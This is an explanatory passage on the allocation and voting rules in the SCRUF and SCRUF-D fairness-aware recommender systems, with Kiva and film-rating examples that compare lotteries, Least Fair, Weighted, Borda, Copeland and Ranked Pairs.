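In *And the Winner Is…* (2020), Sonboli, Burke and colleagues built SCRUF, a predecessor of SCRUF-D, and tested the first allocation rules. SCRUF picked only one fairness concern for each user.

### The 2020 lotteries

SCRUF had a separate re-ranker for each sensitive feature of an item, such as a loan's country. Each re-ranker combined the recommender's score with a fixed bonus for protected items. The researchers applied only one re-ranker per user because bonuses for several features can interact in ways that make them hard to tune. They compared four ways of choosing it:

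- The Fixed Lottery gives every re-ranker the same chance.
- Least Misery always picks the re-ranker whose feature has the lowest fairness score.
- The Dynamic Lottery gives each re-ranker a chance in proportion to its shortfall, the distance between its fairness score and 1.
- The Allocation Lottery uses the same shortfalls but also matches re-rankers to users.

The Dynamic Lottery addresses a weakness in Least Misery. If the recommender rarely returns a feature's protected items, Least Misery may select that feature on every visit and miss chances to improve the others.

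The Allocation Lottery adapts probabilistic serial, a method from economics for sharing out indivisible things by chance. Suppose four lenders arrive together and, based on the shortfalls, the country re-ranker must be used three times and the loan-size re-ranker once. Lenders A and B have more varied histories on loan size, while C and D have more varied histories on country. All four draw probability at the same speed from the re-ranker that suits them best, until it runs out. A and B use up the loan-size re-ranker when each has a 50% chance of getting it, then take their other 50% from country. C and D draw only on country, so they are certain to get it. The Dynamic Lottery would have given all four lenders a 75% chance of country and a 25% chance of loan size.

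Sonboli and colleagues tested the rules on a year of Kiva data and on film ratings. A single loan attracts too few lenders for a recommender to learn from, so they grouped similar loans into 2,673 clusters and kept 4,005 lenders with 110,371 lending actions. The film sample had 6,000 users, 6,037 films and 361,468 ratings. In both datasets, protected items were those with the features that appeared least often in a trial run of the recommender. Protected items on Kiva included loans to men, loans for bicycle repair and loans to Yemen. A fairness score of 1 required protected items to fill half of all slots.

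The researchers put the users in random order and processed them in groups of 0.5%, about 20 lenders at a time on Kiva. They updated the fairness scores once per group, looking back over the previous 20 groups. In the table, "share" is the average share of slots that went to protected items, and "spread" is the standard deviation of fairness over time, calculated from the published variances:

| Rule | Films: nDCG | Share | Spread | Kiva: nDCG | Share | Spread |
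|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.143 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.214 | 0.014 |
| Fixed Lottery | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.323 | 0.033 |
| Least Misery | 0.106 | 0.178 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.322 | 0.030 |
| Dynamic Lottery | 0.104 | 0.170 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.325 | 0.032 |
| Allocation Lottery | 0.109 | 0.171 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.327 | 0.010 |

All four rules gave protected items much more exposure but considerably reduced accuracy. The paper reports a 5.5% accuracy loss for the Allocation Lottery on Kiva, but the loss calculated from its nDCG figures is 16%. The average results of the four rules hardly differ. On films, the Fixed Lottery gave protected items the highest share of exposure, although it uses neither past fairness nor the user's tastes.

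The Allocation Lottery was the steadiest rule on both datasets. This may be because it leaves less to chance. In the example with four lenders, two of the outcomes are certain, so the number of lists each re-ranker gets varies less from group to group.

The random order of users may explain why adapting to past fairness made so little difference. When every group has roughly the same mix of users, fairness scores are unlikely to drift much, so a rule that responds to drift has little to correct.

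### Least Fair, Lottery and Weighted

Probabilistic serial has to allocate several users at once, but SCRUF-D makes a decision for each user on arrival, so the SCRUF-D experiments use simpler rules. Aird and colleagues tested three such rules in the journal paper.

Least Fair is Least Misery under another name. It gives all the allocation weight to the agent with the lowest fairness score, $m$. Lottery draws a single agent at random, and the chance of drawing agent $i$ depends on both its shortfall and its compatibility with the user, $c$:

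$$p_i=\frac{(1-m_i)\,c_i}{\sum_j (1-m_j)\,c_j}$$

Weighted uses the same fractions as shares of influence, so every agent below its target acts at every visit, provided its compatibility isn't zero.

Suppose a lender arrives when the agent for low-funded countries has a fairness score of 0.4 and the large-loan agent has 0.7. The lender has shown little interest in low-funded countries but often funds large loans:

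| | Low-funding agent | Large-loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness score, $m$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Compatibility, $c$ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $(1-m)\,c$ | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Weight under Least Fair | 1 | 0 |
| Chance under Lottery | 43% | 57% |
| Weight under Weighted | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Least Fair picks the agent that is further behind, even though the lender is a poor match for it. The other two rules favor the large-loan agent.

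The 2023 study squares the compatibility, which changes the split in the example from 43–57 to 22–78. Squaring makes each number smaller, but it increases compatibility's influence after the division because it widens the ratio between 0.3 and 0.8 from about 1:2.7 to about 1:7. A footnote in the study incorrectly describes the exponent as reducing that influence.

The division also removes information about how much help the agents need overall. If the large-loan agent is at 1 and the low-funding agent is at 0.98, the low-funding agent gets a weight of 1, just as it would at 0.1. The system promotes the low-funding agent's loans at full strength until the target is met, then stops. A designer who wanted the promotion to taper off would have to make the total weight shrink as the shortfalls do.

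Compatibility has no effect on the split when a lender is equally compatible with both agents, because it cancels out of the formula. Aird and colleagues found that Kiva lenders who were compatible with the large-loan agent were mostly compatible with the country agent too. For those lenders, the formula divides the weight largely according to shortfall.

### Why Lottery and Weighted produce different lists

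Over many visits, Lottery and Weighted give a loan the same average boost. They can still produce different lists, because a loan moves up only if its boost is larger than the gap between its score and the score of the loan above it.

Suppose two agents have equal shares, and an agent acting alone adds 0.5 to the score of each loan it protects. Under Lottery, a loan protected by one of them gets 0.5 at half of all visits and nothing at the rest. Under Weighted, it gets 0.25 every time. The result depends on the gap:

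| Gap to close | Lottery | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Moves up at half of visits | Moves up at every visit |
| 0.3 | Moves up at half of visits | Never moves up |
| 0.6 | Never moves up | Never moves up |

Weighted therefore works better for loans that are already close to the top, and Lottery works better for loans that need a larger boost. Both agents protect large loans from low-funded countries, so these loans get the full 0.5 at every visit under either rule. If most gaps are around 0.3, Weighted will promote these loans and leave the rest where they were.

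The example assumes the choice rule adds up scores. If the rule counts pairwise majorities instead, the agents' smaller weights under Weighted can let the recommender win almost every comparison.

Lottery can leave an agent out for a while by chance. An agent with a 20% chance at each visit has about an 11% probability of missing any given ten visits in a row. Over a window of 100 visits, it would act 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of four, so most of the luck evens out before it much affects the fairness score.

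### When similar users arrive together

An adaptive rule should be most useful when the mix of users changes. For example, Kiva might get an influx of lenders who like large loans after a news story about cooperatives, then an influx with different interests. The real datasets could not be used to test this because users who were compatible with one agent tended to be compatible with the other. For the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues therefore generated artificial users who arrived in three segments. Users in the first segment were compatible with one agent, those in the second were compatible with the other, and those in the third had no strong compatibility with either.

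Least Fair kept assigning visits to the agent with the harder target, although the first users were a poor match for it, and assigned few to the other agent. The researchers call this starvation. Weighted included both agents from the start, so it used the compatible users while they were available.

Starvation under Least Fair can be temporary or permanent. Suppose the low-funding agent is stuck at 0.5 because the recommender returns too few of its loans, and the large-loan agent is at 0.7. Without visits, the large-loan agent's score falls toward the level the recommender achieves unaided. If that level is 0.3, the agent starts to get visits once its score drops below 0.5. If it is 0.6, the agent never gets a visit, and every visit goes to the low-funding agent, which cannot improve. Under Lottery, the large-loan agent would keep some chance of acting in both cases.

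In the 2023 study's detailed comparison, which used Ranked Pairs as the choice rule, Least Fair was fairer than Weighted but lost substantial accuracy. The study concludes, however, that in most cases Least Fair could not improve fairness beyond a certain point because it missed receptive users. Both findings can be true if Ranked Pairs was an exception, but the study doesn't show how often starvation makes the overall result worse.

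The 2024 journal paper repeated the test with a catalogue of 1,000 items and 1,500 artificial users in three segments of 500. About 10% of items were protected for the first agent and 30% for the second. To imitate a biased recommender, the researchers lowered the ratings of protected items, then gave the system each user's top 50 out of 200 rated items. Users in the first segment had an average compatibility of 0.9 with the second agent and 0.1 with the first. The second segment was compatible with the first agent instead, and the third averaged 0.5 for both. The choice rule was always Borda, which adds up points based on rank, so any differences came from the allocation rule.

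The researchers measured the results by cumulative fairness regret, which adds up an agent's shortfall at every visit so far:

$$G_i(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{s}\left(1-m_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $m_i^{(t)}$ is agent $i$'s fairness score at visit $t$. An agent that scores 0.8 on each of 100 visits accumulates a regret of 20. If it then reaches its target, its regret stays at 20 because later scores cannot reduce it. On a graph of regret, a flat stretch means that the agent is meeting its target.

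Aird and colleagues report that Lottery, Weighted and Least Fair all kept regret at least ten times lower than the recommender alone. Lottery and Weighted performed similarly, though Weighted did slightly better for the second agent. Least Fair had the lowest regret for both agents, so starvation did no visible harm in this test. OFair, an older re-ranker designed to serve every protected feature in every list, did only a little better than the recommender alone.

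The paper's own table of overall fairness makes the tenfold improvement hard to accept:

| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Simulated nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 1.117 | 0.133 | 1.0 |
| OFair | 0.630 | 0.113 | 0.7413 |
| Least Fair | 1.197 | 0.193 | 0.9925 |
| Lottery | 1.128 | 0.186 | 0.9963 |
| Weighted | 1.118 | 0.187 | 0.9963 |

The second agent's score rises only from 0.13 to about 0.19. Over 1,500 visits, an average score of 0.19 would give a regret of around 1,200, which is 6% or 7% lower than the 1,300 at 0.13. Both the regret curves and the table show that the three rules helped the second agent, but the size of the improvement differs. The agents may have used an easier target during the run than the researchers used for the table, but the paper does not explain the difference.

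The first agent's figures are easier to reconcile. Without re-ranking, its overall score is already above 1, but its regret is high. Both can be true because an average over the whole run can hide long periods of unfairness when compatible users all arrive together.

The artificial users' true preferences are unknown, so the researchers treated the recommender's original order as correct. Simulated nDCG therefore measures how far each rule moved items from that order. It can't show whether people would like the new lists, because it counts even a change they would welcome as a loss. Least Fair lowered nDCG by 0.75% and the other two rules lowered it by 0.37%, both small losses.

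The test also favors rules that use compatibility, because the researchers generated each user's tastes from that user's compatibility scores, with some random noise. On Kiva, an agent has to infer compatibility from past loans, and a lender's history may reflect what the site displayed. Artificial users also never leave because of a bad list of recommendations.

### Comparing one agent's score with another's

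All three rules require that one agent's fairness score of 0.4 indicate a greater need than another agent's 0.7. Besides the contrast with revenue, the designers argue in the 2023 study that agents can measure different things and still be comparable because they all report scores in a standard form.

Scores on the same range can still mean different things. Suppose the last 100 lists had ten slots each and contained 50 large loans, each in a different list. If the large-loan agent's target is 20% of slots, it has reached a quarter of that target and scores 0.25. If its target is at least one large loan in every list, it scores 0.5. If the low-funding agent scores 0.4, Least Fair would pick the large-loan agent under the first target and the low-funding agent under the second.

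Lottery and Weighted are less sensitive to the choice of measure. If the lender is equally compatible with both agents, the large-loan agent's share is 56% under the first and 45% under the second.

Changing a target has a similar effect. If large loans fill 5% of slots, raising the target from 10% to 20% halves the score and gives the agent more visits. People who set a target are therefore also setting a priority, whether or not they realize it.

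The assumption is easier to defend as a policy than as a fact. One organization creates all the agents, so it can decide that a score of 0.5 should mean the same urgency for each and adjust the measures until that seems right. The segmented experiments don't show how hard this adjustment is, because both agents in them used the same measure.

Compatibility scores raise the same problem. Sonboli and colleagues measured a lender's flexibility on each feature by entropy across the feature's values. As the formula is written, a lender who divides loans evenly among eight countries scores 3, while one who divides them evenly between men and women scores 1, the maximum for two values. Without rescaling, most lenders would seem to suit the country re-ranker better than the gender one, simply because there are more countries.

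### Users who avoid the cost

Directing fairness agents toward flexible users can limit the overall loss of accuracy, but those users may bear most of that loss. Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022), in *Who Pays?*, define the cost of fairness to a user as the value of the recommender's own list minus the value of the fairness-aware list. They ask whether it is fair for people with broad tastes to bear this cost while people with narrow tastes get exactly what they like.

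Farastu and colleagues also point out that users have an incentive to hide the breadth of their tastes. Social choice theorists call an allocation rule bossy if a person can report different preferences and change what others get without changing what they get themselves. Farastu and colleagues extend the idea to users who accept a small loss to avoid a larger one. Suppose a user's best list is worth 1.0, and fairness lowers it to 0.90. By clicking only on mainstream items, the user misleads the recommender a little and gets a list worth 0.96, with no fairness agent acting on it. Other users' lists then lose more value if the system must still deliver the same total fairness; otherwise, the providers of protected items lose exposure.

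*Who Pays?* is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show that anyone behaves this way. The strategy seems unlikely on Kiva, where building a false profile would mean lending real money to borrowers the lender would not otherwise have chosen. It would be easier on a streaming site. The burden would be uneven even if nobody tried to mislead the system, because many people do have narrow tastes.

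How far this applies to SCRUF-D depends on the allocation rule. The paper's main example is PFAR, an earlier algorithm that gives fairness more weight for users with diverse tastes. Lottery and Weighted, as written, don't do this, because the shares sum to 1 for each user. A lender with a compatibility of 0.05 for both agents gets the same shares as one with 0.8 for both. Under these two rules, a lender with narrow tastes avoids the agents entirely only if compatibility is exactly 0 for every agent that is below its target. Under Least Fair, even zero compatibility would not exempt the lender.

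Narrow lenders can still lose less because the recommender gives low scores to loans outside their interests, and an agent's boost may be too small to move those loans up. Farastu and colleagues similarly note that if personalized fairness were dropped, some users would still lose more than others, because the recommender has already learned how each user feels about protected items.

They discuss two other remedies. One is to require a minimum contribution from every user, such as one protected item in every list. This is simple, but users who keep seeing items they don't care for may learn to skip them. The other is to cap the loss for any one user. A cap doesn't stop people from avoiding the loss, but it limits how much of it they can shift onto another user. The published methods for capping loss calculate all users' lists in one batch, so they don't fit a system that responds to each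 user on arrival.

Aird and colleagues suggest adding another fairness agent to handle the problem. It would compare each user's final list with the recommender's original and track how much the losses vary between users. They did not build this agent. Besides the measure of variation, its definition would need to specify what the agent prefers when a user arrives. It might, for example, support the recommender's original order for users who have already lost a lot.

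Spreading the loss evenly among users increases the total loss. Suppose a protected loan lowers the value of a list by 0.02 for a flexible lender and 0.10 for a narrow one, and Kiva needs 100 such lists. The total loss is 2 if all the lists go to flexible lenders and 6 if they are divided equally between flexible and narrow lenders. Whether the more even split is worth tripling the total loss is itself a question of fairness. Compatibility-based allocation defaults to the lower total unless someone adds a constraint.

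### Saving visits for rare users

None of the SCRUF-D rules accounts for who might arrive next, so an agent can miss a rare compatible user. Aird and colleagues suggest treating allocation as an online matching problem, as advertising systems do, with a budget of users for each agent. An agent with a budget of 20 visits in every 100 would have a reason to skip a mildly interested lender and wait for a more interested one, if it had some forecast of future arrivals.

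Researchers in online fair division study a simpler version of this problem, in which goods arrive one at a time and the system must give each to a claimant immediately and permanently. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (2025) includes recommendation exposure as an example and examines what kinds of information about the future are enough to guarantee a fair result.

Some guarantees need no forecast. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) cites a result for giving each good to a random claimant, much as the Fixed Lottery gave each user to a random re-ranker. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of the $n$ claimants gets at least a fraction on the order of $1/\log(n/\delta)$ of their proportional share, allowing for one extra good. This result does not carry over directly to SCRUF-D, because a claimant in the model gets the full value of each good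 it receives, whereas a fairness agent assigned to a user's visit may still be outvoted by the recommender.

The allocation rule would therefore need an estimate of what an agent could achieve with a visit, as well as a forecast of arrivals. The journal paper notes that some agents' items appear often in the recommender's lists and are easy to promote, while others' rarely appear, and proposes that the system learn from experience how much each agent gains from acting. *FAIRGate* (2026), which selects among predefined fairness policies for each list, similarly checks which changes to the list are feasible as well as which policy applies.

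Looking ahead can also create a new kind of unfairness. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a system that assigns refugees to places and holds back capacity for a perfect match who might arrive later. One person might get a good place while a nearly identical person is sent to a remote area with few opportunities. A recommender that saved an agent's budget could likewise treat two similar lenders differently, although the stakes would be far lower. The paper's remedy is to give indistinguishable people the same chances. It applies this to people who arrive in batches, such as a week's intake of asylum seekers, whereas Kiva's lenders arrive one at a time.

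## Choice rules: adding scores and counting pairwise wins

Once the allocation rule has set the agents' weights, the choice rule combines their lists, or ballots, with the recommender's. Aird and colleagues tested four choice rules. Rescoring and Borda add points from all voters, so an item can rise by collecting a little support from each. Copeland and Ranked Pairs compare items two at a time and decide each comparison by weighted majority, so support from voters with a minority of the weight may not affect the result.

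### Adding up points

Additive aggregation gives item $v$ the final score

$$S(v)=\lambda\,g_0(v)+(1-\lambda)\sum_i \beta_i\,g_i(v)$$

Here $g_0(v)$ is the recommender's contribution to the item and $g_i(v)$ is agent $i$'s. The recommender's share of the total weight is λ, and the agents divide the rest according to their allocation weights, β.

Under Rescoring, the recommender contributes its predicted score, and each agent gives a fixed boost, δ, to the items it protects. The six-loan example used Rescoring with a δ of 1, so the health agent's boost was worth 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, on the recommender's scale. A health loan could therefore pass any other loan that the recommender scored less than 0.33 higher.

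Each agent can have its own δ. For the Kiva data in the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues used 0.3 for the country agent and 0.6 for the large-loan agent, because large loans had more trouble reaching their target. This makes δ a second way to set priorities, since large loans get twice the boost even when the allocation rule weights the two agents equally.

Borda ignores predicted scores, uses only each item's place on a ballot, and doesn't require choosing a δ. With six loans, a voter gives five points to its first choice, four to its second and so on down to zero for its last. The rule multiplies these points by the voter's weight and adds them up for each loan.

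Papers scale λ differently, so the same value can give the recommender a minority of the total weight in one paper and a majority in another. In the six-loan example, λ is a share, so 0.75 leaves 0.25 for the agents. In the journal paper's experiments, Aird and colleagues use λ alongside agent weights that already sum to 1, which amounts to dropping the factor $(1-\lambda)$ from the formula. A λ of 1 then gives the recommender half the total weight, and a λ of 0.6 gives it 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. In the paper on heterogeneous fairness, Aird and colleagues use a recommender weight of 0.6 to mean 60% of the total, or 1.5 times the agents' combined weight.

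### Comparing items in pairs

Pairwise aggregation starts by comparing every pair of items, adding up the weights of the voters who rank each one higher. A voter with three times the weight therefore counts the same as three identical voters. SCRUF-D makes these comparisons with Whalrus, an open-source Python library of voting rules. In an example from the documentation of Whalrus' *MatrixWeightedMajority*, two voters with weights of 3 and 1 disagree about a pair, so one item gets 3/4 of the weight and the other gets 1/4.

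Copeland's rule gives an item one point for each pairwise comparison it wins and half a point for each draw, then sorts the items by their total points. The size of a win does not affect the score.

Ranked Pairs takes the size of each win into account:

1. Compare every pair of items and note the winner and the weight behind it.
2. Sort the wins from largest to smallest.
3. Go down the list and lock in each win, but skip any that would contradict the wins already locked in.
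4. Read the final ranking from the locked wins.

Contradictions arise because majority preferences can run in a circle even when every voter has a consistent order. For example, loan A is a small loan from a well-funded country, B is a small loan from a low-funded country, and C is a large loan from a low-funded country. Each agent puts the loans it protects first and otherwise follows the recommender's order:

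| Voter | Weight | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 4 | A, B, C |
| Low-funding agent | 3 | B, C, A |
| Large-loan agent | 2 | C, A, B |

Loan A beats loan B by 6 to 3, B beats loan C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each loan has one win, so Copeland ties all three. Ranked Pairs considers the wins from the widest margin to the narrowest. It locks in B over C, then A over B, which together put A above C. It then skips C's win over A because that would contradict this order, so the final ranking is A, B, C. The documentation of Whalrus' *MatrixRankedPairs* includes an example with the same ballots and weights.

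In this case, Ranked Pairs returns the recommender's order, even though both agents prefer C to A and together outweigh the recommender. C loses its advantage because the low-funding agent also protects B and ranks B and C in the same order as the recommender.

*BallotRank* (2026) proposes a rule that competes with Ranked Pairs and is based on PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. It argues that the designers of Ranked Pairs mainly wanted to find a single winner and that the full ranking is an afterthought. This criticism is relevant to recommendation lists, where second and third place also bring exposure. But Ranked Pairs does produce a complete order, and its original purpose doesn't show that the lower places are wrong.

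### The six loans under each rule

Borda needs a full ranking from the health agent, so assume that the agent puts the two health loans, v5 and v2, first and otherwise follows the recommender's order. With the recommender's ties broken to give v6, v4, v5, v3, v1, v2, the health agent's ballot is v5, v2, v6, v4, v3, v1. The recommender has a weight of 0.75 and the agent 0.25:

| Loan | Rescoring | Borda | Copeland |
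|---|---|---|---|
| v6 | 0.45 | **4.5** | **5** |
| v4 | 0.375 | 3.5 | 4 |
| v5 | **0.475** | 3.5 | 3 |
| v3 | 0.225 | 1.75 | 2 |
| v1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| v2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Rescoring puts v5 first. Borda puts v6 first and leaves v4 and v5 tied for second. Copeland and Ranked Pairs both return the recommender's order unchanged.

Borda and Copeland are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026), which studies how to set the order in which people choose from a set of objects, gives formulas for both. With voter weights added, they are

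$$\text{Borda}(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}W(v,u)\qquad \text{Copeland}(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\mathbb{1}\left[W(v,u)>\tfrac12\right]$$

where $W(v,u)$ is the share of the weight that prefers $v$ to $u$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (This version of Copeland gives nothing for a draw.) Loan v5 has a share of 0.25 against v6, 0.25 against v4 and 1 against each of the other three. Borda adds these up to get 3.5. Copeland first rounds each share to 0 or 1, so the health agent's two quarters disappear and v5 gets 3.

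For the first lender, the rules disagree only about the order, because v4, v5 and v6 fill the three slots in every case. For the second lender, they disagree about whether an African loan appears at all. The Africa agent's ballot is v1, v2, v6, v4, v5, v3. At 0.75 to 0.25, Rescoring puts v1 in third place, but Borda gives it 2 points against 2.5 for v5, so the lender sees no African loan. The number of African loans among the top three depends on the recommender's share:

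| Rule | No African loans | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Above 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.77 | Below 0.67 |
| Borda | Above 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Below 0.33 |
| Copeland or Ranked Pairs | Above 0.5 | Never | Below 0.5 |

The Africa agent's target is one African loan in every list. Rescoring and Borda both give exactly one over a range of weights, but under the pairwise rules the number of African loans jumps from zero to two as the weight changes.

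### Why the recommender weight acts as a switch

The jump happens because there are only two voters. When the recommender and the agent agree about a pair of loans, the loan they prefer gets all the weight. When they disagree, the heavier voter's choice wins, whether that voter has 51% of the weight or 99%. The pairwise results therefore always match the heavier voter's ballot. Since that ballot is a consistent order, there are no cycles, and both pairwise rules return it.

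The lighter voter affects the order of two items only when the heavier voter ties them. If the recommender's tie between v1 and v2 had been left in place, the health agent would have moved v2 ahead of v1. Predicted scores rarely tie exactly, so the lighter voter has little influence in practice.

Aird and colleagues observed the switch in the journal paper's experiment on film ratings. When the allocation rule picked a single agent, Copeland and Ranked Pairs each gave the same result at every tested λ below 1, the value at which the recommender and the agent have equal weight.

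Borda responds more gradually. Take an agent that protects a single loan and otherwise copies the recommender's order. If there are $n$ candidates and the recommender put the loan in place $r$, the loan gets $n-\lambda r-(1-\lambda)$ points, where λ is the recommender's share. A loan that the recommender put higher, in place $t$, gets $n-t-(1-\lambda)$. The protected loan passes it if $t$ is greater than $\lambda r$. A protected loan that starts in 12th place would therefore move as follows:

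| Recommender's share | Place under Borda | Place under Copeland or Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11th | 12th |
| 0.7 | 9th | 12th |
| 0.4 | 5th | 1st |
| 0.2 | 3rd | 1st |

A switch can still meet a fairness target over many visits, because the allocation rule stops using an agent once its fairness score reaches 1. If protected loans fill 60% of the slots when the agent acts and none when it doesn't, the agent must act on one visit in three to meet a 20% target. One lender in three then gets a list made up mostly of protected loans, while the others see none. Adding up points can spread the same exposure more evenly.

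Replacing the recommender's single ballot with many could make its influence gradual instead of all-or-nothing. In the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues suggest, as future work they did not test, drawing random rankings from the recommender's scores, so that loans with similar scores change places often and loans with very different scores rarely do. If the recommender has 0.75 of the weight and ranks v6 above v5 in 60% of the random ballots, v6 gets 0.45. v5 gets 0.3 from the recommender and 0.25 from the health agent, so it wins the pair with 0.55. It would lose if the recommender ranked v6 higher in more than two-thirds of its ballots. The fairness agents could therefore win close calls without overturning the recommender's strong preferences.

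### Several agents at once

Weighted allocation brings several agents into the vote, so the recommender can lose its majority, but the loans the agents protect can still lose. If the recommender has 0.4 of the weight and the low-funding and large-loan agents have 0.3 each, the agents have a majority between them. A small loan from a low-funded country still loses by 0.4 to 0.3 to a loan that the recommender prefers and neither agent protects, if the large-loan agent is indifferent. Only a large loan from a low-funded country, which both agents protect, can win, by 0.6 to 0.4.

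Aird and colleagues attribute the weak effect of Weighted allocation under Copeland and Ranked Pairs in the 2023 study to the agents seldom supporting the same items, which let the recommender outvote them one at a time.

An agent's influence can also jump for reasons unrelated to its own concern. When the large-loan agent meets its target, its allocation weight falls to zero and the low-funding agent's share rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The low-funding agent used to lose nearly every comparison on which it disagreed with the recommender. Now it wins all of them, and loans from low-funded countries move to the top. Under Rescoring, the same change would only double the boost for these loans.

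*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which matches workers with jobs by building on SCRUF-D's approach, draws a similar contrast from earlier research on voting. Rules that pick majority winners favor matches with broad support, while Borda also tends to favor niche objectives. The arithmetic here fits that tendency, but Borda doesn't guarantee niche objectives a place. At a recommender share of 0.75, it left the Africa agent with nothing in the top three.

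### Binary and cascaded ballots

How an agent orders the items that its fairness concern doesn't distinguish can decide the result. In their paper on heterogeneous fairness, Aird and colleagues describe two kinds of ballot. A binary ballot has two levels, with the protected items tied at the top and the rest tied below. A cascaded ballot uses the recommender's preferences to order the items within each level, as the health agent's ballot did above.

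Binary ballots contain many ties. If two of 50 candidates are large loans, the large-loan agent has a preference only in pairs that match a large loan against a small one, which make up 96 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The other 92% are ties. A cascaded ballot breaks those ties by repeating the recommender's preferences, which in effect gives the recommender extra votes.

With one agent and a pairwise rule, it makes no difference which kind the agent uses. Where the agent is indifferent, the recommender decides the pair anyway. With several agents, the difference can be decisive. Give the recommender 0.2 of the weight and each of two agents 0.4. A loan that only the first agent protects meets an unprotected loan that the recommender prefers:

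| Second agent's ballot | Weight for the protected loan | Weight for the other loan |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, so it abstains on this pair | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cascaded, so it copies the recommender | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The protected loan wins in the first case and loses in the second, although neither agent's fairness concern has changed. (By default, Whalrus gives half an indifferent voter's weight to each item instead of leaving it out. The result would be 0.6 to 0.4, which is still a win for the protected loan.)

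The general rule is that, against an unprotected loan that the recommender prefers, a protected loan needs supporters who outweigh the recommender if ballots are binary, but supporters with more than half of all the weight if ballots are cascaded. The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. With the recommender still at 0.2 and the agents sharing the rest equally, a loan needs this many agents behind it:

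| Number of agents | Weight of each | Needed with binary ballots | Needed with cascaded ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3 | 7 |

In the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues estimate that Kiva would need five to ten agents. Few loans are likely to fall under four of five concerns, or seven of ten, so a pairwise rule with cascaded ballots would mostly return the recommender's order, even if the recommender had only a fifth of the weight.

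Adding agents also weakens each one's effect under Rescoring, but there is no threshold to reach. With a δ of 0.5, the value used in the paper on heterogeneous fairness, support from one of five agents moves a loan above any unprotected loan whose score is less than 0.4 higher. With ten agents, the difference must be less than 0.2.

Under Borda, the kind of ballot affects how many points an agent gives each loan. If tied items split the points for the places they occupy, a binary ballot from the health agent gives 4.5 points each to v5 and v2 and 1.5 each to the other four loans. With weights of 0.75 to 0.25, v6 still comes first and v4 and v5 still tie for second, but v2 now ties with v1. Under the cascaded ballot, v2 finished slightly ahead because the health agent put v1 last.

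### How the pairwise rules break ties

Copeland and Ranked Pairs handle ties differently, and the difference matters more with binary ballots. When two items have equal weight in a pairwise comparison, Copeland gives each half a point. This is also the default in Whalrus' *MatrixMajority*, the function that turns weights into wins. Ranked Pairs has to put one item ahead of the other, and in the 2023 study it did so at random.

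If the recommender and the health agent have exactly equal weight in the six-loan example, every pair on which they disagree is a draw. Copeland then gives 4 points each to v5 and v6, 3 to v4, 2 to v2, 1.5 to v3 and 0.5 to v1. Borda would give the same scores, because no pairwise result needs rounding. The result is a compromise between the two ballots. Ranked Pairs with random tie-breaking could instead return the recommender's order, the agent's order or one of several orders in between.

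Ties between wins of the same size cause a separate problem for Ranked Pairs. In the earlier example with loans A, B and C, suppose that both agents use binary ballots. The low-funding agent is now indifferent between B and C, and the large-loan agent between A and B. With an indifferent voter's weight split in half, B beats C by 5.5 to 3.5, A beats B by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Ranked Pairs locks in B over C first, but the other two wins are the same size:

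- If A over B comes next, the final order is A, B, C.
- If C over A comes next, the final order is B, C, A.

A coin toss decides whether loan A, which no agent protects, comes first or last. Leaving indifferent voters out of the count, which the Whalrus software offers as an option, would remove the coin toss. A would then beat B with 4/7 of the remaining weight, more than the 5/9 with which C beats A, so A would always come first. In this example, the option determines which loan gets the most exposure.

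Aird and colleagues think tie-breaking may explain why Ranked Pairs and Copeland behaved so differently on artificial data in the 2023 study. Random tie-breaking allows many possible orders, and in many of them the recommender's preferences dominate.

Finding out which orders are possible can also be hard. Running Ranked Pairs once is easy, but Electowiki's *Ranked Pairs* notes that checking whether any way of breaking the ties would let a particular candidate win is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. An organization that wanted to explain why a loan never ranked first might not be able to tell whether a different tie-break could have put it there.

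### What each rule uses and what it costs

Rescoring is the only one of the four rules that uses the size of the gaps between predicted scores. For example, an African loan might be fifth on two lenders' recommendation lists, but 0.02 below the top score for the first lender and 0.4 below for the second. A boost of 0.1 moves the loan to first place for the first lender and might not move it at all for the second. Borda and the pairwise rules treat the two lenders the same because the loan is fifth on both ballots. Rescoring therefore makes larger changes where predicted scores are close, which may help explain why it preserved accuracy relatively well in the experiments.

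However, δ has to match the recommender's scale. A boost of 0.5 is half a star if the recommender predicts ratings from one to five, but half the range if scores run from 0 to 1. An engineer who replaces the recommender may have to tune δ again. Rules that use only rankings avoid this problem, and they don't require the health agent's score of 1 and the recommender's 0.6 to measure the same thing.

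The rules also differ in how much work they take:

| Rule | What it uses from the ballots | What the designer tunes | Work for $n$ items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Scores | λ, and δ for each agent | Grows with $n$ |
| Borda | Places | λ | Grows with $n$ |
| Copeland | The winner of each pair | λ, in large steps | Grows with $n^2$ |
| Ranked Pairs | The winner of each pair and the size of the win | λ, in large steps, and a tie-break | At least $n^2$ |

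Aird and colleagues give the growth rates for Rescoring, Borda and Copeland, excluding the time needed to sort the items. Ranked Pairs makes the same comparisons as Copeland, then sorts the wins and checks each one for cycles.

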